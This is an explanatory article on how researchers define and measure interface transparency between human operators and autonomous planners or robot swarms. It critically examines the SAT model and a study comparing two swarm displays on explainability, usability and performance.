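# Measuring explainability, usability and performance as transparency factors in human-machine teaming

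## What interface transparency means for an operator

Interface transparency is the degree to which an interface lets a person understand what an autonomous machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. It is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems. It became pressing as robots and planning software began to act with less direct control, because people still have to supervise these machines and usually make the final decision. Much of the research comes from military robotics, though driving and aviation raise the same problem. Researchers cannot observe transparency directly, so they measure qualities that they expect to produce it or result from it. The main ones are explainability (how well the system conveys the reasons for its behaviour), usability (how effectively and efficiently people can use the interface, and how satisfied they are with it)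 and performance (how well the person and machine do the task together).

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a laboratory task from IMPACT, a US Department of Defense project, in which a software planner proposes which unmanned vehicles to send on a mission and by which routes. A participant reviews the plan and has to accept it or change it. Suppose the planner passes over the vehicle nearest the target and picks one farther away. The choice may be sound because the nearer vehicle lacks equipment the task requires. Or it may rest on a constraint that no longer matters, which the participant knows from an intelligence report but the planner cannot detect.

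The person in this position is the operator, who forms a human-machine team with the planner. Comprehension is the operator's actual understanding of the machine's state, reasoning and likely next actions. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the machine will help achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is what the operator does, such as accepting the plan. Reliance does not always match trust. An operator with doubts may accept a plan because there is no time to check it, and one who generally trusts the planner may still overrule it because of the intelligence report.

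More transparency does not necessarily lead to more trust. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) state in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, that showing operators a machine is unreliable should make them trust the machine less. They hope for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand.

### What the machine should convey

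Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, drew up an early inventory of what such an operator needs to know. Lyons, then at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, thought that researchers had narrowed transparency too far, to explanations of a robot's behaviour. One half of the inventory, robot-to-human transparency, covers what the robot should convey about itself and its surroundings, and it has four parts:

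- The *intentional model* covers what the robot is for and the broad rules it follows towards people, including whether it might ever override an instruction.
- The *task model* covers its current goal, its progress, its capabilities and its errors. In Lyons's example a search-and-rescue robot hovers over one spot for a long time. An operator who knows that it is checking a victim for signs of life will leave it alone, while one who believes that it is returning to base will suspect a fault.
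- The *analytical model* covers how the robot reaches decisions. If the operator knows that it combines satellite imagery with ground sensors, and hears that someone has compromised the ground sensors, the operator can take more manual control.
- The *environment model* covers terrain, weather, hostile activity and time limits.

The other half, robot-of-human transparency, concerns what the robot registers about the people it works with. A *teamwork model* specifies who is responsible for each task and how much autonomy the robot currently has. A *human state model* covers the operator's workload, stress or fatigue. If the robot detects overload, for example, it might recommend taking over more of the work.

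A screen cannot teach an operator all of this during a mission, and Lyons does not expect it to. Training can supply much of the intentional and analytical models beforehand. Lyons also advises caution about studies in which novices use a robot only briefly, because deeper knowledge of the system could change how people see it and rely on it. The same caution applies to the planner experiments, whose participants were college students.

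Chen and colleagues focused more narrowly on the content of the interface, and their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model has become a common reference point in robotics. Its structure follows the psychologist Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, a person's knowledge of a changing environment. Endsley distinguished perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. SAT lists, level by level, the information that should help an operator do each of these things with respect to a machine.

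| Level | Situation awareness (in the operator) | SAT (on the interface) | In the vehicle case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perception of the basic elements | The machine's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | The planner proposes the farther vehicle |
| 2 | Comprehension of what the elements mean together | Its reasoning, and the constraints behind the plan | The nearer vehicle lacks the necessary equipment |
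| 3 | Projection of the near future | Predicted results, chances of success, and uncertainty | Likely arrival time, and how firm the estimate is |

The two middle columns look similar, but situation awareness is cumulative, since people project from what they have understood, while the SAT levels are separate bundles of information. Chen and colleagues allow that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action (level 1) and its predicted outcome (level 3), not the reasoning (level 2). This is plausible, but the experiments in the 2018 review that compared SAT levels did not test it, because none had a display with levels 1 and 3 alone. They added one level at a time, starting with either level 1 or levels 1 and 2 together.

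The 2018 review also extends the SAT model. Human and machine should each convey their goals, reasoning and projections to the other, which brings the model closer to Lyons's two-way inventory. In the vehicle case, the operator could tell the planner to drop the obsolete constraint and see a revised plan.

A third definition comes from research on robot swarms. In *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) define transparency as the principle of providing easy-to-use information, in an exchange between operator and machines, to promote comprehension of intent, roles, performance, plans and reasoning. They found that earlier writers had called transparency a communication, a process, a method, a mechanism, a property, an emergent characteristic, an explanation and a quality. In a companion paper, *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*,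 Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) explain that "principle" is meant to cover identifying which factors affect transparency, how they influence one another, and how to design for them.

The definition usefully includes ease of use in transparency, whereas SAT deals mainly with content. But it makes transparency a principle for designers to follow, and a principle does not come in amounts. Yet the same authors conclude that one display "provided better transparency" than another, and warn that too much transparency can overload an operator. In that warning, transparency can only mean the quantity of information, because better understanding does not overload an operator.

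### Information shown and information understood

Definitions throughout the literature differ in where they place transparency. Some place it on the display. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) uses transparency levels to describe which internal information a machine communicates, and treats this as "distinct from but designed to support" situation awareness. Others place it in the exchange between human and machine. Lyons and Havig, in *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context*, define it as a method of establishing shared intent and shared awareness between the two. Still others place it in the operator's mind. In *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, Alonso and de la Puente (2018) quote a definition of transparency as the extent to which users understand a robot's ability, intent and constraints. They call transparency a "suitcase" word because people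 have given it so many meanings.

Even a single study can be cited for two different definitions of transparency. Lyons describes a 2006 experiment by Kim and Hinds as treating transparency as the user's understanding of why a robot behaved unexpectedly. Alonso and de la Puente quote the same work as defining it as "the robot offering explanations of its actions". These definitions differ because a robot can offer an explanation that the user doesn't understand.

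In the vehicle case, a screen could list every constraint in the planner's calculation, along with each vehicle's fuel state, equipment and sensor readings, in several pages of text. The reason for passing over the nearest vehicle would be somewhere on the third page. This display would disclose everything, but an operator with half a minute to decide would learn nothing from it. Chen and colleagues describe an alternative, due to Kilgore and Voshell, in which the size of a vehicle's icon shows how soon it can arrive and the icon's opacity shows how well it fits the task. The nearest vehicle appears large but faint. This display gives far less information, but the operator can see at a glance why the planner chose another vehicle.

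*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes an experiment in which participants guided a convoy while RoboLeader, a software go-between for an operator and a team of robots, recommended changes of route. One group received only the recommendation. A second group also received a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third received both the reason and the age of that information, such as one hour. Giving the reason alone appeared to improve route choices and reduce complacency, the habit of going along with the machine too readily. Participants who were also told the age of the information did about as badly as those given no reason, but reported more trust than those given the reason alone.

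According to the review, this result occurred because the extra item was ambiguous. An hour-old fog report might mean that the fog has since cleared or that it has thickened. So the result does not show that more reasoning is harmful in general. In a second experiment, where participants had information about both routes, giving reasons seemed to hurt people prone to complacency more than it helped anyone.

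The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US expert committee, separates display transparency, which helps operators understand a system in real time, from explainability, which gives the reasons for an action afterwards. The committee thinks operators in fast-moving situations will rely mainly on the display to make decisions, and that explanations will mostly improve their understanding for the next occasion. The report also borrows the word "soliloquies" for machine explanations that recite an entire chain of reasoning, sometimes in terms the listener cannot follow.

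Operators can sometimes understand a machine that discloses little. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* points out that people who know a task well can often infer a machine's intent from its visible actions alone. Disclosure is therefore neither sufficient for understanding nor always necessary, so the two should be distinguished when reading any claim that an interface is "transparent".

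### Looking through the machine

The word "transparency" also has an almost opposite meaning. Wheeler, in *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, follows Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty in calling a tool transparent when its user sees through it to the task. A carpenter who hammers well, for example, attends to the work and hardly notices the hammer. Engineers use the word similarly in remote operation, where, Alonso and de la Puente explain, a transparent system gives the operator a realistic perception of the distant environment, and the operator should not feel the equipment in between. Takayama (2011), in *Perspectives on agency*, describes the same contrast as the difference between interacting with robots and interacting through robots that are "invisible-in-use".

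Wheeler shows that a device can be transparent in one sense but not the other. A technician may fully understand a device that has their complete attention, and so is not invisible to them. A user may also work smoothly with a device without noticing it or understanding how it works.

Wheeler imagines a shopping trolley that colour-codes food by healthiness, using a neural network that sometimes misclassifies. The colours fit so easily into shopping that the shopper follows the wrong ones without noticing. The large, faint icon could affect the operator with the vehicle plan in the same way. It makes the planner's reason easy to take in, and after a hundred missions the operator may act on it without asking whether the planner's assessment of the vehicle is correct. An interface can therefore feel effortless even when the operator has stopped thinking about the machine, so its ease of use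 doesn't show that the operator understands the machine.

### Why transparency needs indirect measures

A researcher can list what a screen shows, but an operator's understanding of it also depends on training, time and the task, and can't be observed directly. Researchers therefore choose something they can record to represent that understanding, such as an answer to a question, a rating or a decision to reject a plan. This choice is called an operationalisation. A measure is valid to the extent that it tracks the quality it represents rather than something else.

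Studies of transparency can define the term so differently that they have little else in common. Besides the Kim and Hinds experiment, Lyons cites one study that defined transparency as understanding how reliable a system is, and another that defined it as telling users about a tool's tendency to err in a given context. An interface could do well by one of these definitions and badly by another.

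Operators' decisions are easy to count, but an operator who accepts every plan unread will get a perfect score for as long as the planner is right. The IMPACT researchers therefore also included wrong recommendations and checked whether participants rejected them. Even a correct rejection does not show whether the operator understood the planner's mistake or preferred another vehicle.

Ratings of transparency may also be hard to separate from ratings of trust and acceptance. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire on which people who have watched videos of a robot rate statements such as "It is clear to me what the robot does". A statistical model that treated transparency as a single quality fitted the answers poorly in English, German and Italian; a model with three parts (illegibility, explainability and predictability)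 fitted best. The team had no earlier validated scale for comparison, so they compared theirs with questionnaires on trust and acceptance. The scores correlated so strongly that a reviewer asked whether all three were measuring the same thing. The team replied that changing the robot's transparency changed scores on their questionnaire more than scores on the other two.

That is reasonable evidence that the scale measures *perceived* transparency, but it does not show that the perception is correct. Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach (2026) observe that people may feel no lack of transparency precisely when they do not understand what a technology is doing. The operator in the vehicle case could therefore give a satisfied rating while completely misreading the plan.

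To catch the misreading, a researcher needs records of both the operator's beliefs and the machine's actual state and reasons, so that the two can be compared. The machine's state and reasons are easy to record for a planner that works from explicit constraints. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) criticizes the field for mostly treating the internal states of AI systems as unobservable or irrelevant and judging teams by human-side measures alone. With systems that learn, researchers may have to approximate the machine's internal picture of the task, which makes the standard for checking the operator's beliefs uncertain too.

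## How explainability, usability and performance came to be singled out

Timing, clutter, workload, reliability and the operator's skill could all plausibly matter to a researcher studying transparency indirectly, but no single experiment can measure everything. The choice of explainability, usability and performance goes back to *Transparency* (2019), a literature review by Roundtree, Goodrich and Adams. They wanted to find out what research on other machines could offer people who supervise robot swarms, which are large groups of simple robots that coordinate among themselves.

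Roundtree, Goodrich and Adams collected factors that affect transparency, or are affected by it, from several areas of human-machine research. They drew the links between these factors as a concept map, a diagram in which an arrow from one factor to another means that the first influences the second. The map was meant to help designers decide what to build into an interface by showing them how the factors relate.

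On the map, a direct factor has its own link to transparency, while an indirect factor connects to it through something else. Timing, for example, is indirect because, as Roundtree and colleagues explain, information can't explain anything unless its timing and quantity suit what an operator can take in. In one longer chain, a display that is hard to use can leave the operator unsure what the swarm is doing, which can lead to poor judgements and then to dissatisfaction.

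### Counting the links

The group's two 2020 papers each used part of this map. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (the visualization paper) compared two displays, and *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (the interactions paper) compared combinations of displays and decision algorithms. In both, Roundtree and colleagues chose the direct factors with the highest total degree, which is the number of arrows pointing to a factor plus the number leaving it.

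A small invented map shows how the count works. It has eleven arrows connecting transparency, four direct factors (explainability, usability, performance and directability) and three indirect ones (timing, workload and satisfaction). The direct factors have these links:

| Direct factor | Arrows in, from | Arrows out, to | Total degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | usability, timing | transparency, performance | 2 + 2 = 4 |
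| Usability | none | transparency, explainability, workload, satisfaction | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Performance | transparency, explainability, workload | satisfaction | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Directability | none | transparency | 0 + 1 = 1 |

A researcher following the rule would keep explainability, usability and performance, and drop directability. The three remaining factors each have four links, but all of usability's are outgoing and most of performance's are incoming. Total degree counts incoming and outgoing links together, so it can't show this difference.

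### What the selection left out

The visualization paper has five direct factors: the three that the group chose, plus information and understanding. Roundtree and colleagues did not count information and understanding as high-degree factors, reasoning that explainability uses information to communicate and to promote understanding. This reason is conceptual rather than numerical, and merging factors this way can change the ranking.

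The invented map could also include understanding, with an arrow coming in from explainability and arrows going out to transparency, performance, workload and satisfaction. Explainability, performance and understanding would then have five links each, and usability, still with four, would fall outside the top three. If the researcher then merged understanding into explainability, the arrow between them would disappear. Two of understanding's other arrows would duplicate ones explainability already has, and the remaining two would pass to explainability. Explainability would end up with six links, performance would return to four, and usability would again be among the leaders. A ranking by degree therefore depends on what the researcher treats as one factor, though this example doesn't show whether anything similar happened on the real map.

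The merger has a second cost, which is that it puts giving a reason and grasping it back under one heading.

The interactions paper has seven direct factors. The two additions are observability, the ability to be perceived, and directability, the operator's ability to guide how the machine solves a problem. Roundtree and colleagues set both aside because they had few links. Other researchers put the same qualities at the centre:

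- Slides from a 2021 briefing, published by the National Academies, list observability, predictability and directability as a transparency framework in its own right, alongside SAT.
- *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), which adapts a standard control loop for self-adjusting software to teams of people and drones, makes observability and predictability the focus of its transparency goal.
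- The National Academies report on human-AI teaming includes directability among its definitions and makes it mutual, so that each party can influence the other.

In the visualization paper, Roundtree and colleagues describe their research questions as covering the direct factors "exclusive of trust", but that sentence doesn't explain why trust was left out. Operators using one of the displays seemed to issue more commands, and the paper suggests that they may have trusted the swarm less or misunderstood its behaviour. Measuring trust could have helped to separate these explanations.

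The interactions paper also added indirect factors to the map. It took control and reliability from research on swarms, and added memorability, or how easily an operator can remember something, so that the group could assess one of its metrics. In that case the group chose a factor to suit a measure, although the map was meant to guide the choice of measures.

### From links to measures

Roundtree and colleagues' selection rule justifies measuring these three factors only if the map records real relations, well-connected factors are informative about transparency, and informative factors make good indicators.

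The links on the map are plausible, and several have an obvious mechanism. For example, a hard-to-use display can confuse its operator. But a map compiled from literature includes only links that somebody chose to write about, so a popular topic will collect links faster than a neglected one, whatever their real importance. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025), a systematic review of a neighbouring field, illustrates how uneven such attention can be. It finds that evaluations concentrate on particular metrics and that user studies often neglect a system's explanatory and transparency components. The emphasis also varies with the audience, as design goals for novices include usability and acceptance, while those for data experts focus on performance.

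It is unclear whether links found with other machines hold for swarms. In their 2019 review, Roundtree and colleagues counted only seven evaluations of how transparency influences interaction between people and robot collectives, six on swarms moving through space and one on a colony choosing a site. They also noted that earlier swarm research assumed perfect communication, which real swarms won't have. When their own experiments found correlations that the map lacked, they recorded the additional relationships.

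Even if every arrow is correct, counting arrows doesn't measure how strong each influence is. Directability has only one link on the invented map, but that link could matter more than all of usability's links combined. For example, an operator who cannot tell the planner to drop an obsolete constraint may never find out what the planner would do without it.

A large number of incoming links can make a factor less informative about transparency. If a team's score depends equally on five unrelated things, one of which is transparency, then transparency accounts for a fifth of the variation in the score, a correlation of about 0.45. With ten such causes, the correlation falls to about 0.32. The score is still useful because it changes when any of the causes does, but it is hard to tell from the score which one changed.

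*Characterization of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming* (2022) illustrates the problem with an imagined rescue after an earthquake. A pilot flies one aircraft and guides a swarm of ground vehicles that collect victims. A low collection rate shows that something needs to improve, but not whether the trouble lies in the swarm, the pilot or the interaction between them. The framework therefore adds indicators that can help locate the trouble. For example, collisions or a swarm that breaks apart point to the swarm, and measures of the pilot's mental state can reveal overload. The five kinds of indicator are mission performance, swarm automation, interaction, task complexity and human state. Choosing measures by what they can help locate seems better than counting links, at least when the aim is to find out why an interface failed.

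An informative factor also needs its own measure, but the 2020 papers are inconsistent about which factors a measure covers. Both use situation awareness probes, which are questions put to the operator during the task and scored against the true state of the swarm. In the tables of the visualization paper, Roundtree and colleagues link probe accuracy to performance and understanding, but not to explainability. In the interactions paper, they also link it to explainability and to observability, a factor they had passed over. They do this even though the papers draw on the same 56 participants and share many of the same scores.

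### Causes and effects of transparency

Measurement theorists call an indicator *formative* if it helps to produce the quality it indicates, and *reflective* if it results from that quality. Income and education are formative indicators of socioeconomic status because they help to make up a person's status, while thermometer readings are reflective indicators of a fever because the fever causes them.

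The distinction determines whether a researcher should expect the measures to agree. Two thermometers under the same tongue should agree, and if they don't, at least one is faulty. Income and education need not agree, because plenty of well-educated people earn little. A researcher who discards one good thermometer loses almost no information, but discarding income changes what "socioeconomic status" means.

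Roundtree and colleagues describe explainability and usability as means of implementing transparency in a display, and performance as a way to assess it. On this account, explainability and usability are formative indicators of transparency and performance is a reflective one, so the three should not be expected to vary together as three measurements of the same quantity would.

The cases below use invented numbers to illustrate this. In all of them, performance is an effect of transparency and correlates with it at 0.8. When explainability and usability are also effects, each correlates with transparency at 0.8. When they are causes of transparency, each has a weight of 0.5 and influences performance only through transparency.

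| Assumption | Explainability with usability | Either one with performance |
|---|---|---|
| All three are effects of transparency | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Explainability and usability are unrelated causes | 0 | 0.40 |
| They are causes that work against each other | −0.50 | 0.20 |

The figure of 0.64 is 0.8 × 0.8, since the measures have only transparency in common. When the causes are unrelated, the correlation with performance is 0.5 × 0.8. In the last row, giving more reasons also clutters the display, so explainability tends to rise as usability falls. The fall in usability cancels half of explainability's contribution to transparency, and the correlation drops to (0.5 − 0.25) × 0.8.

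A researcher who found no correlation between explainability and usability would therefore need to know which assumption applies before drawing any conclusion. If both are effects, the result is a sign that something is wrong with the measures. If both are causes, they need not correlate, and it would be a mistake to drop one because they don't.

In practice, the 2020 papers do not consistently treat the factors as formative. Their research question about explainability is whether the display promoted operator comprehension, which is a result of using the display. A list of the reasons shown on a screen would measure explainability as a cause. Operators' answers to questions are closer to an effect, so they should correlate much more strongly with performance. Usability ratings raise a similar difficulty if researchers collect them after the task, because an operator who has just done well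 may rate the interface more generously. The expected correlation with performance therefore depends on how researchers measure a factor as well as on which factor they measure.

### Other ways to arrange the factors

In *Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture*, Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues (2021) replace the network with a hierarchy. Transparency is at the top, with interpretability (broadly, how far a person can make sense of a system's workings), explainability and predictability beneath it. They chose this structure partly because writers often use "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. Transparency in turn contributes to situation awareness, and so makes trustworthy teaming possible.

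Hepworth and colleagues cite the 2019 review, but their three components do not include usability or performance. They do include predictability, which is only an indirect factor in the interactions paper. Part of the disagreement is about what "transparency" means. Adams, who co-wrote the review, also calls transparency "the overall concept" covering a broader set of characteristics, in the abstract of a talk at Oregon State University. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) treats transparency as one concept alongside explainability and traceability (the ability to reconstruct and audit the swarm's behaviour afterwards). There, explainability means giving each person selected reasons at the right moment, because raw transparency can overwhelm, so an interface could become more explainable by showing less.

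Whether performance is treated as part of transparency matters most for what an experiment can establish. In the visualization paper, Roundtree and colleagues use better team performance as part of their evidence that one display provided better transparency. The same result cannot then also show that transparency improves performance. Hepworth and colleagues avoid this circularity by leaving performance out of their concept of transparency. A researcher could measure its components first and then test whether teams perform better when they are present. The drawback is that these components do not explicitly include ease of use.

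## An experiment that measured all three: supervising four robot swarms

Roundtree and colleagues based both of their 2020 papers on one task, in which a single operator helps four simulated swarms at once. Each swarm has 200 drones, so the operator supervises far more machines than anyone could follow individually. The swarms search an urban area of about two square kilometres. Each has a base, called a hub, which it has to move to the best site within 500 metres before searching again from the new position.

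The drones behave roughly like honeybees looking for a new hive. A drone that discovers a site assesses its value, then flies back to the hub and tries to recruit others. Support builds until enough drones back the same site. A swarm can do this without a person, but slowly. Sites near the hub also have an advantage, because drones return from them sooner and recruit more often. The main decision algorithm, called the consensus model here, partly adjusts for distance, but swarms running it alone still chose the best site only about 74% of the time.

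### How the operator steers a swarm

Every drone starts out uncommitted and switches to favouring a site once it supports one. When 30% of the swarm (60 drones) favour the same site, the swarm commits to it. At 50% (100 drones) the swarm starts to move, and the operator can no longer intervene. Before then, the operator has three commands:

- *Investigate* switches ten uncommitted drones to favouring a site of the operator's choice. The operator can repeat it to build up support.
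- *Abandon* returns a site's supporters to the uncommitted state and makes the swarm ignore that site. The operator needs to issue it only once, and can cancel it later.
- *Decide* makes the swarm stop searching and move to the chosen site. It works only if at least 30% of the swarm already supports that site.

Suppose 50 drones in one swarm favour a mediocre site near the hub and 30 favour a better one farther away. Three investigate commands would bring the better site to 60 supporters, enough for a decide command. The operator could also abandon the nearer site, which would free its 50 supporters to back another site. If the operator does neither, the nearer site may reach 100 supporters first.

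The operator also has to keep two swarms from choosing the same site. Only the first to arrive can occupy it, and the other has to go back to its old position.

### The two displays

The every-drone display shows each drone as a dot on a map, coloured yellow if it is uncommitted, green if it favours a site, and blue if it is committed or moving. Drones that favour the same site form a visible stream between it and the hub. Each site is a green box, and more valuable sites are a brighter green.

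The abstract display does not show individual drones. Each swarm appears as one box with four quadrants, one for each state a drone can be in, and a quadrant brightens as more drones enter that state. Each site has a green half showing its value and a blue half showing its support from the swarm that backs it most. The blue half does not identify that swarm, so if two swarms are within range, the operator has to look elsewhere to find out which one supports the site.

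On both displays, the operator can right-click to open pop-up windows with exact figures, such as the percentage of each swarm that supports a site.

The analysis included 28 participants for each display. After training and practice, each participant did an easy part, with the best sites near the hubs, and a hard part, with the best sites farther away. Each part lasted about ten minutes. Once a minute the researchers asked a situation awareness probe, such as "What collectives are investigating Target 3?", with twelve probes per participant. They analysed each participant's first twelve decisions.

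### Which measure stood for which factor

The table gives the consensus model's results and the factors to which Roundtree and colleagues assigned each measure. "Significant" means that, by their test, a difference at least this large had a 5% or lower probability of arising by chance.

| Measure | Factors | Every-drone display | Abstract display | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Performance | 65.3% | 89.9% | Yes |
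| Correct choices (best site chosen) | Performance | 75.0% | 88.4% | Yes |
| Decision time | Performance | 4.32 min | 3.97 min | Yes |
| Screen area covered while answering a probe | Usability, performance | 30.1% | 31.4% | Yes |
| Value of the chosen site (67 to 100) | Usability | 90.3 | 92.1 | No |
| Delay between a swarm's commitment and a decide command | Usability | 0.68 min | 0.65 min | No |
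| Best site wrongly abandoned | Explainability, usability | 32.4% | 43.6% | No |
| Pop-up open when abandoning a site | Explainability, usability | 23.9% | 33.8% | No |
| Left-clicks on swarms in the 15 seconds before a probe | Explainability, usability | 1.64 | 1.95 | Yes |
| Right-clicks on sites in the 15 seconds before a probe | Explainability, usability | 1.68 | 1.52 | No |

No measure in this table belongs to explainability alone. Some of the assignments look arbitrary. For example, the value of the chosen site counts towards usability and the share of correct choices counts towards performance, though both measure how good the final choice was.

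Operators performed better with the abstract display. Compared with the swarms acting alone, operators using this display raised the share of correct choices by about 14 percentage points and saved about 50 seconds per decision. Those using the every-drone display saved about 30 seconds per decision but raised the share of correct choices by only about one percentage point.

Roundtree and colleagues nevertheless report that one-point improvement as highly significant, probably because of the test they used. Each human decision scored either 0 or 100, while the simulated scores had a median of 70 and appear to be averages over several decisions. A test that compares ranks places every correct human decision above most of the simulated scores, even when the two averages are almost equal.

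### How the abstract display came out ahead

Roundtree and colleagues had eight hypotheses, all favouring the abstract display. They concluded that four held: operators would have better awareness and lower workload, people of differing abilities would perform alike, frustration would be lower, and the team would perform better. The other four, two on comprehension and two on usability, did not hold. They called the usability result inconclusive but still judged the abstract display more transparent, because performance was higher and seemed to depend less on the operator's abilities. They kept this conclusion in the 2021 journal version in *Swarm Intelligence*.

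Roundtree and colleagues rejected the hypothesis of better understanding with the abstract display, which is odd given the evidence. People using that display answered significantly more probes correctly, including those about comprehension (88.4% against 72.3%), and rated their own awareness significantly higher. Roundtree and colleagues rejected the hypothesis because the same people more often abandoned the best site, but that difference was not significant. The researchers also accepted the hypothesis about frustration on a nonsignificant difference, so they seem to have given more weight to the direction of the averages than to the significance tests.

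The abandonment figures are too weak to support that conclusion. In the interactions paper, Roundtree and colleagues report about 0.1 abandon commands per decision, or roughly one per person over twelve decisions. The paper's count of abandoned sites that already had more than 10% support comes to about two per person. On either count, someone who abandoned only one site, the wrong one, could score 100%. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between the displays runs from 5 percentage points in favour of the abstract display to 27 against it.

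Abandoning the best site is not always a mistake, either. If two swarms are heading for the same excellent site, an operator following instructions has to turn one away, and abandon is the obvious command for that. The measure does not distinguish these cases from misreadings. A swarm had about four sites to choose from, so an operator choosing at random would abandon the best one about a quarter of the time. Both groups abandoned it more often than that, which suggests that failing to see which site was best was not the only problem.

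The claim about ability has a different weakness. With the every-drone display, people who did better on a spatial reasoning test also answered slightly more probes correctly, with a correlation of 0.17. Roundtree and colleagues found no such correlation for the abstract display. But half of the people using it scored above 90% on the probes, which left little room for differences in ability to show. Harder probes might have revealed the same dependence on ability.

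### One measure counted several times

Roundtree and colleagues used probe accuracy for three of their four research questions, those on how the display influenced the operator, on comprehension and on performance. Probe accuracy helped confirm the hypotheses about both awareness and performance, so those two results are not fully independent, because a fault in the probes would affect both.

The probes may well have had this kind of fault. Sixteen of the 24 questions depended on information in the pop-up windows. In the interactions paper, people using the abstract display kept the window for the site they eventually chose open for 31% of the decision time, compared with 22% for people using the every-drone display. Someone with the right window open can answer a question without having followed the swarm's progress. The higher probe scores could reflect a habit of keeping windows open as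 well as a better grasp of the situation.

The labels may also have affected the probe scores. Swarms had Roman numerals and sites had ordinary numbers, and Roundtree and colleagues note that people using the every-drone display frequently confused the two. An operator who reports on Site 3 when asked about Swarm III gets the answer wrong, even if they understand both well. Different labels might narrow the gap in probe accuracy even if the display still showed every drone.

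The abandonment measure had the opposite effect from probe accuracy. This unreliable percentage was used to test both comprehension hypotheses and one of the two usability hypotheses, so it contributed to three of the four hypothesis failures.

The same click can also count in favour of a display under one factor and against it under another. Suppose an operator right-clicks a site, reads that 28% of one swarm supports it, and issues an investigate command to push support over the threshold. Roundtree and colleagues treat looking up such information as a way of justifying an action, which counts in favour of explainability. They also expected the better display to need fewer interactions, so the same click counts against usability. On its own, a high click count could mean either that the windows are useful or that the icons are inadequate.

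A researcher could reduce this ambiguity by linking each click to what happened next. If operators who open a window then choose better sites than those who don't, the window probably contained useful information. If they keep reopening it and choose no better, the display is probably hard to read. Roundtree and colleagues correlated clicks with correct choices and found only weak relationships, some positive and some negative. They recommend eye tracking to find out what operators look at before they act.

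### Two groups tested separately

The comparison between the displays also combines two separate studies. Participants at Vanderbilt University used the abstract display, and participants at Oregon State University used the every-drone display. Roundtree and colleagues reanalysed the Vanderbilt data with the methods they used for the Oregon State data. Participants were not randomly assigned to a display, so any difference between the two universities could contribute to the result.

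The groups were fairly similar on the characteristics that the researchers recorded. The Vanderbilt participants scored slightly lower for spatial reasoning and video-game skill, which makes it less likely that they did better because they were more able. But the two studies used different monitors and software, and nobody recorded the size of the Vanderbilt screen, so the researchers used the Oregon State screen's dimensions to calculate clutter on both displays. The displays also differed in their icons, outlines and animations, so even if the studies had otherwise matched perfectly, the comparison could not have shown that leaving out the drones made the difference.

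The 56 participants each made twelve of the analysed decisions, 672 in total. In their statistical tests of decision time and correct choices, Roundtree and colleagues treated all 672 as independent. This exaggerates the amount of evidence, because one person's decisions are likely to resemble each other. A hasty operator, for example, will tend to be hasty throughout.

A rough correction shows how much this could matter. Suppose the correlation between any two decisions by the same person is only 0.1. Twelve decisions then carry as much information as

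12 / (1 + 11 × 0.1) ≈ 5.7

independent ones, and the 672 decisions are worth about 320. The difference in decision time, which had a probability of 0.03, would rise to about 0.13 and no longer be significant. The difference in correct choices (297 out of 336 against 252 out of 336) would survive, with a probability of about 0.002. The probe comparison does not have this problem, because the researchers used one score per person. So the abstract group's advantage in correct choices and probe accuracy is fairly secure, while its advantage in speed is not.

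Two other results in the visualization paper are hard to reconcile with its own numbers. Participants left-clicked on sites an average of 186 times with the abstract display and 98 times with the every-drone display. The paper lists this difference as not significant, although it is more than five times its standard error. Roundtree and colleagues also conclude that longer decisions were generally more successful on both displays. But the correlations between decision time and success were negative, at −0.27 for the every-drone display and −0.11 for the abstract one, which means that slower decisions were less often correct. The correlation was positive, at 0.18, only for hard decisions on the abstract display.

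### Adding a second decision model

Operators work with an algorithm as well as a display, and the algorithm determines how much work is left for them. In the interactions paper, Roundtree and colleagues therefore compared the consensus model with a baseline model. Under the baseline model, the drones search for sites and assess them but cannot agree on one, so the operator has to build up support with investigate commands and make the final choice. Each participant used both models on the display they already had.

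| Measure | Consensus, every-drone | Consensus, abstract | Baseline, every-drone | Baseline, abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 75.0% | 88.4% | 75.3% | 92.9% |
| Decision time | 4.32 min | 3.97 min | 5.67 min | 5.32 min |
| Probe accuracy | 65.3% | 89.9% | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| Best site wrongly abandoned | 32.4% | 43.6% | 18.6% | 21.0% |
| Investigate commands per decision | 2.10 | 1.78 | 8.72 | 4.74 |

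Roundtree and colleagues concluded that no single combination of model and display provided the best transparency. They judged the baseline model better for comprehension, because operators were more involved and abandoned the best site less often. They judged the every-drone display better for usability and the abstract display better for performance. They also concluded that designers cannot get the most transparent system simply by combining the best model with the best display, because the two influence each other.

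The performance figures give only limited support for that last step. The abstract display had a similar advantage with both models. It was 0.35 minutes faster with each. With the consensus model, it raised correct choices by about 13 percentage points and probe accuracy by about 25. With the baseline model, the gains were about 18 and 19 points. No combination was best overall, mainly because the consensus model was faster and the baseline model was more accurate, at least with the abstract display. Which model is better depends on how much an extra minute or so matters, which can't be determined from a transparency measure.

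The researchers favoured the every-drone display on usability partly because people using it issued fewer decide commands and, in general, fewer abandon commands. But investigate commands were far more common than either, and when all three are counted, the abstract display required less intervention. Under the consensus model, people issued about 2.6 commands per decision with the every-drone display and 2.4 with the abstract one. Under the baseline model, they issued about 9.9 and 5.9.

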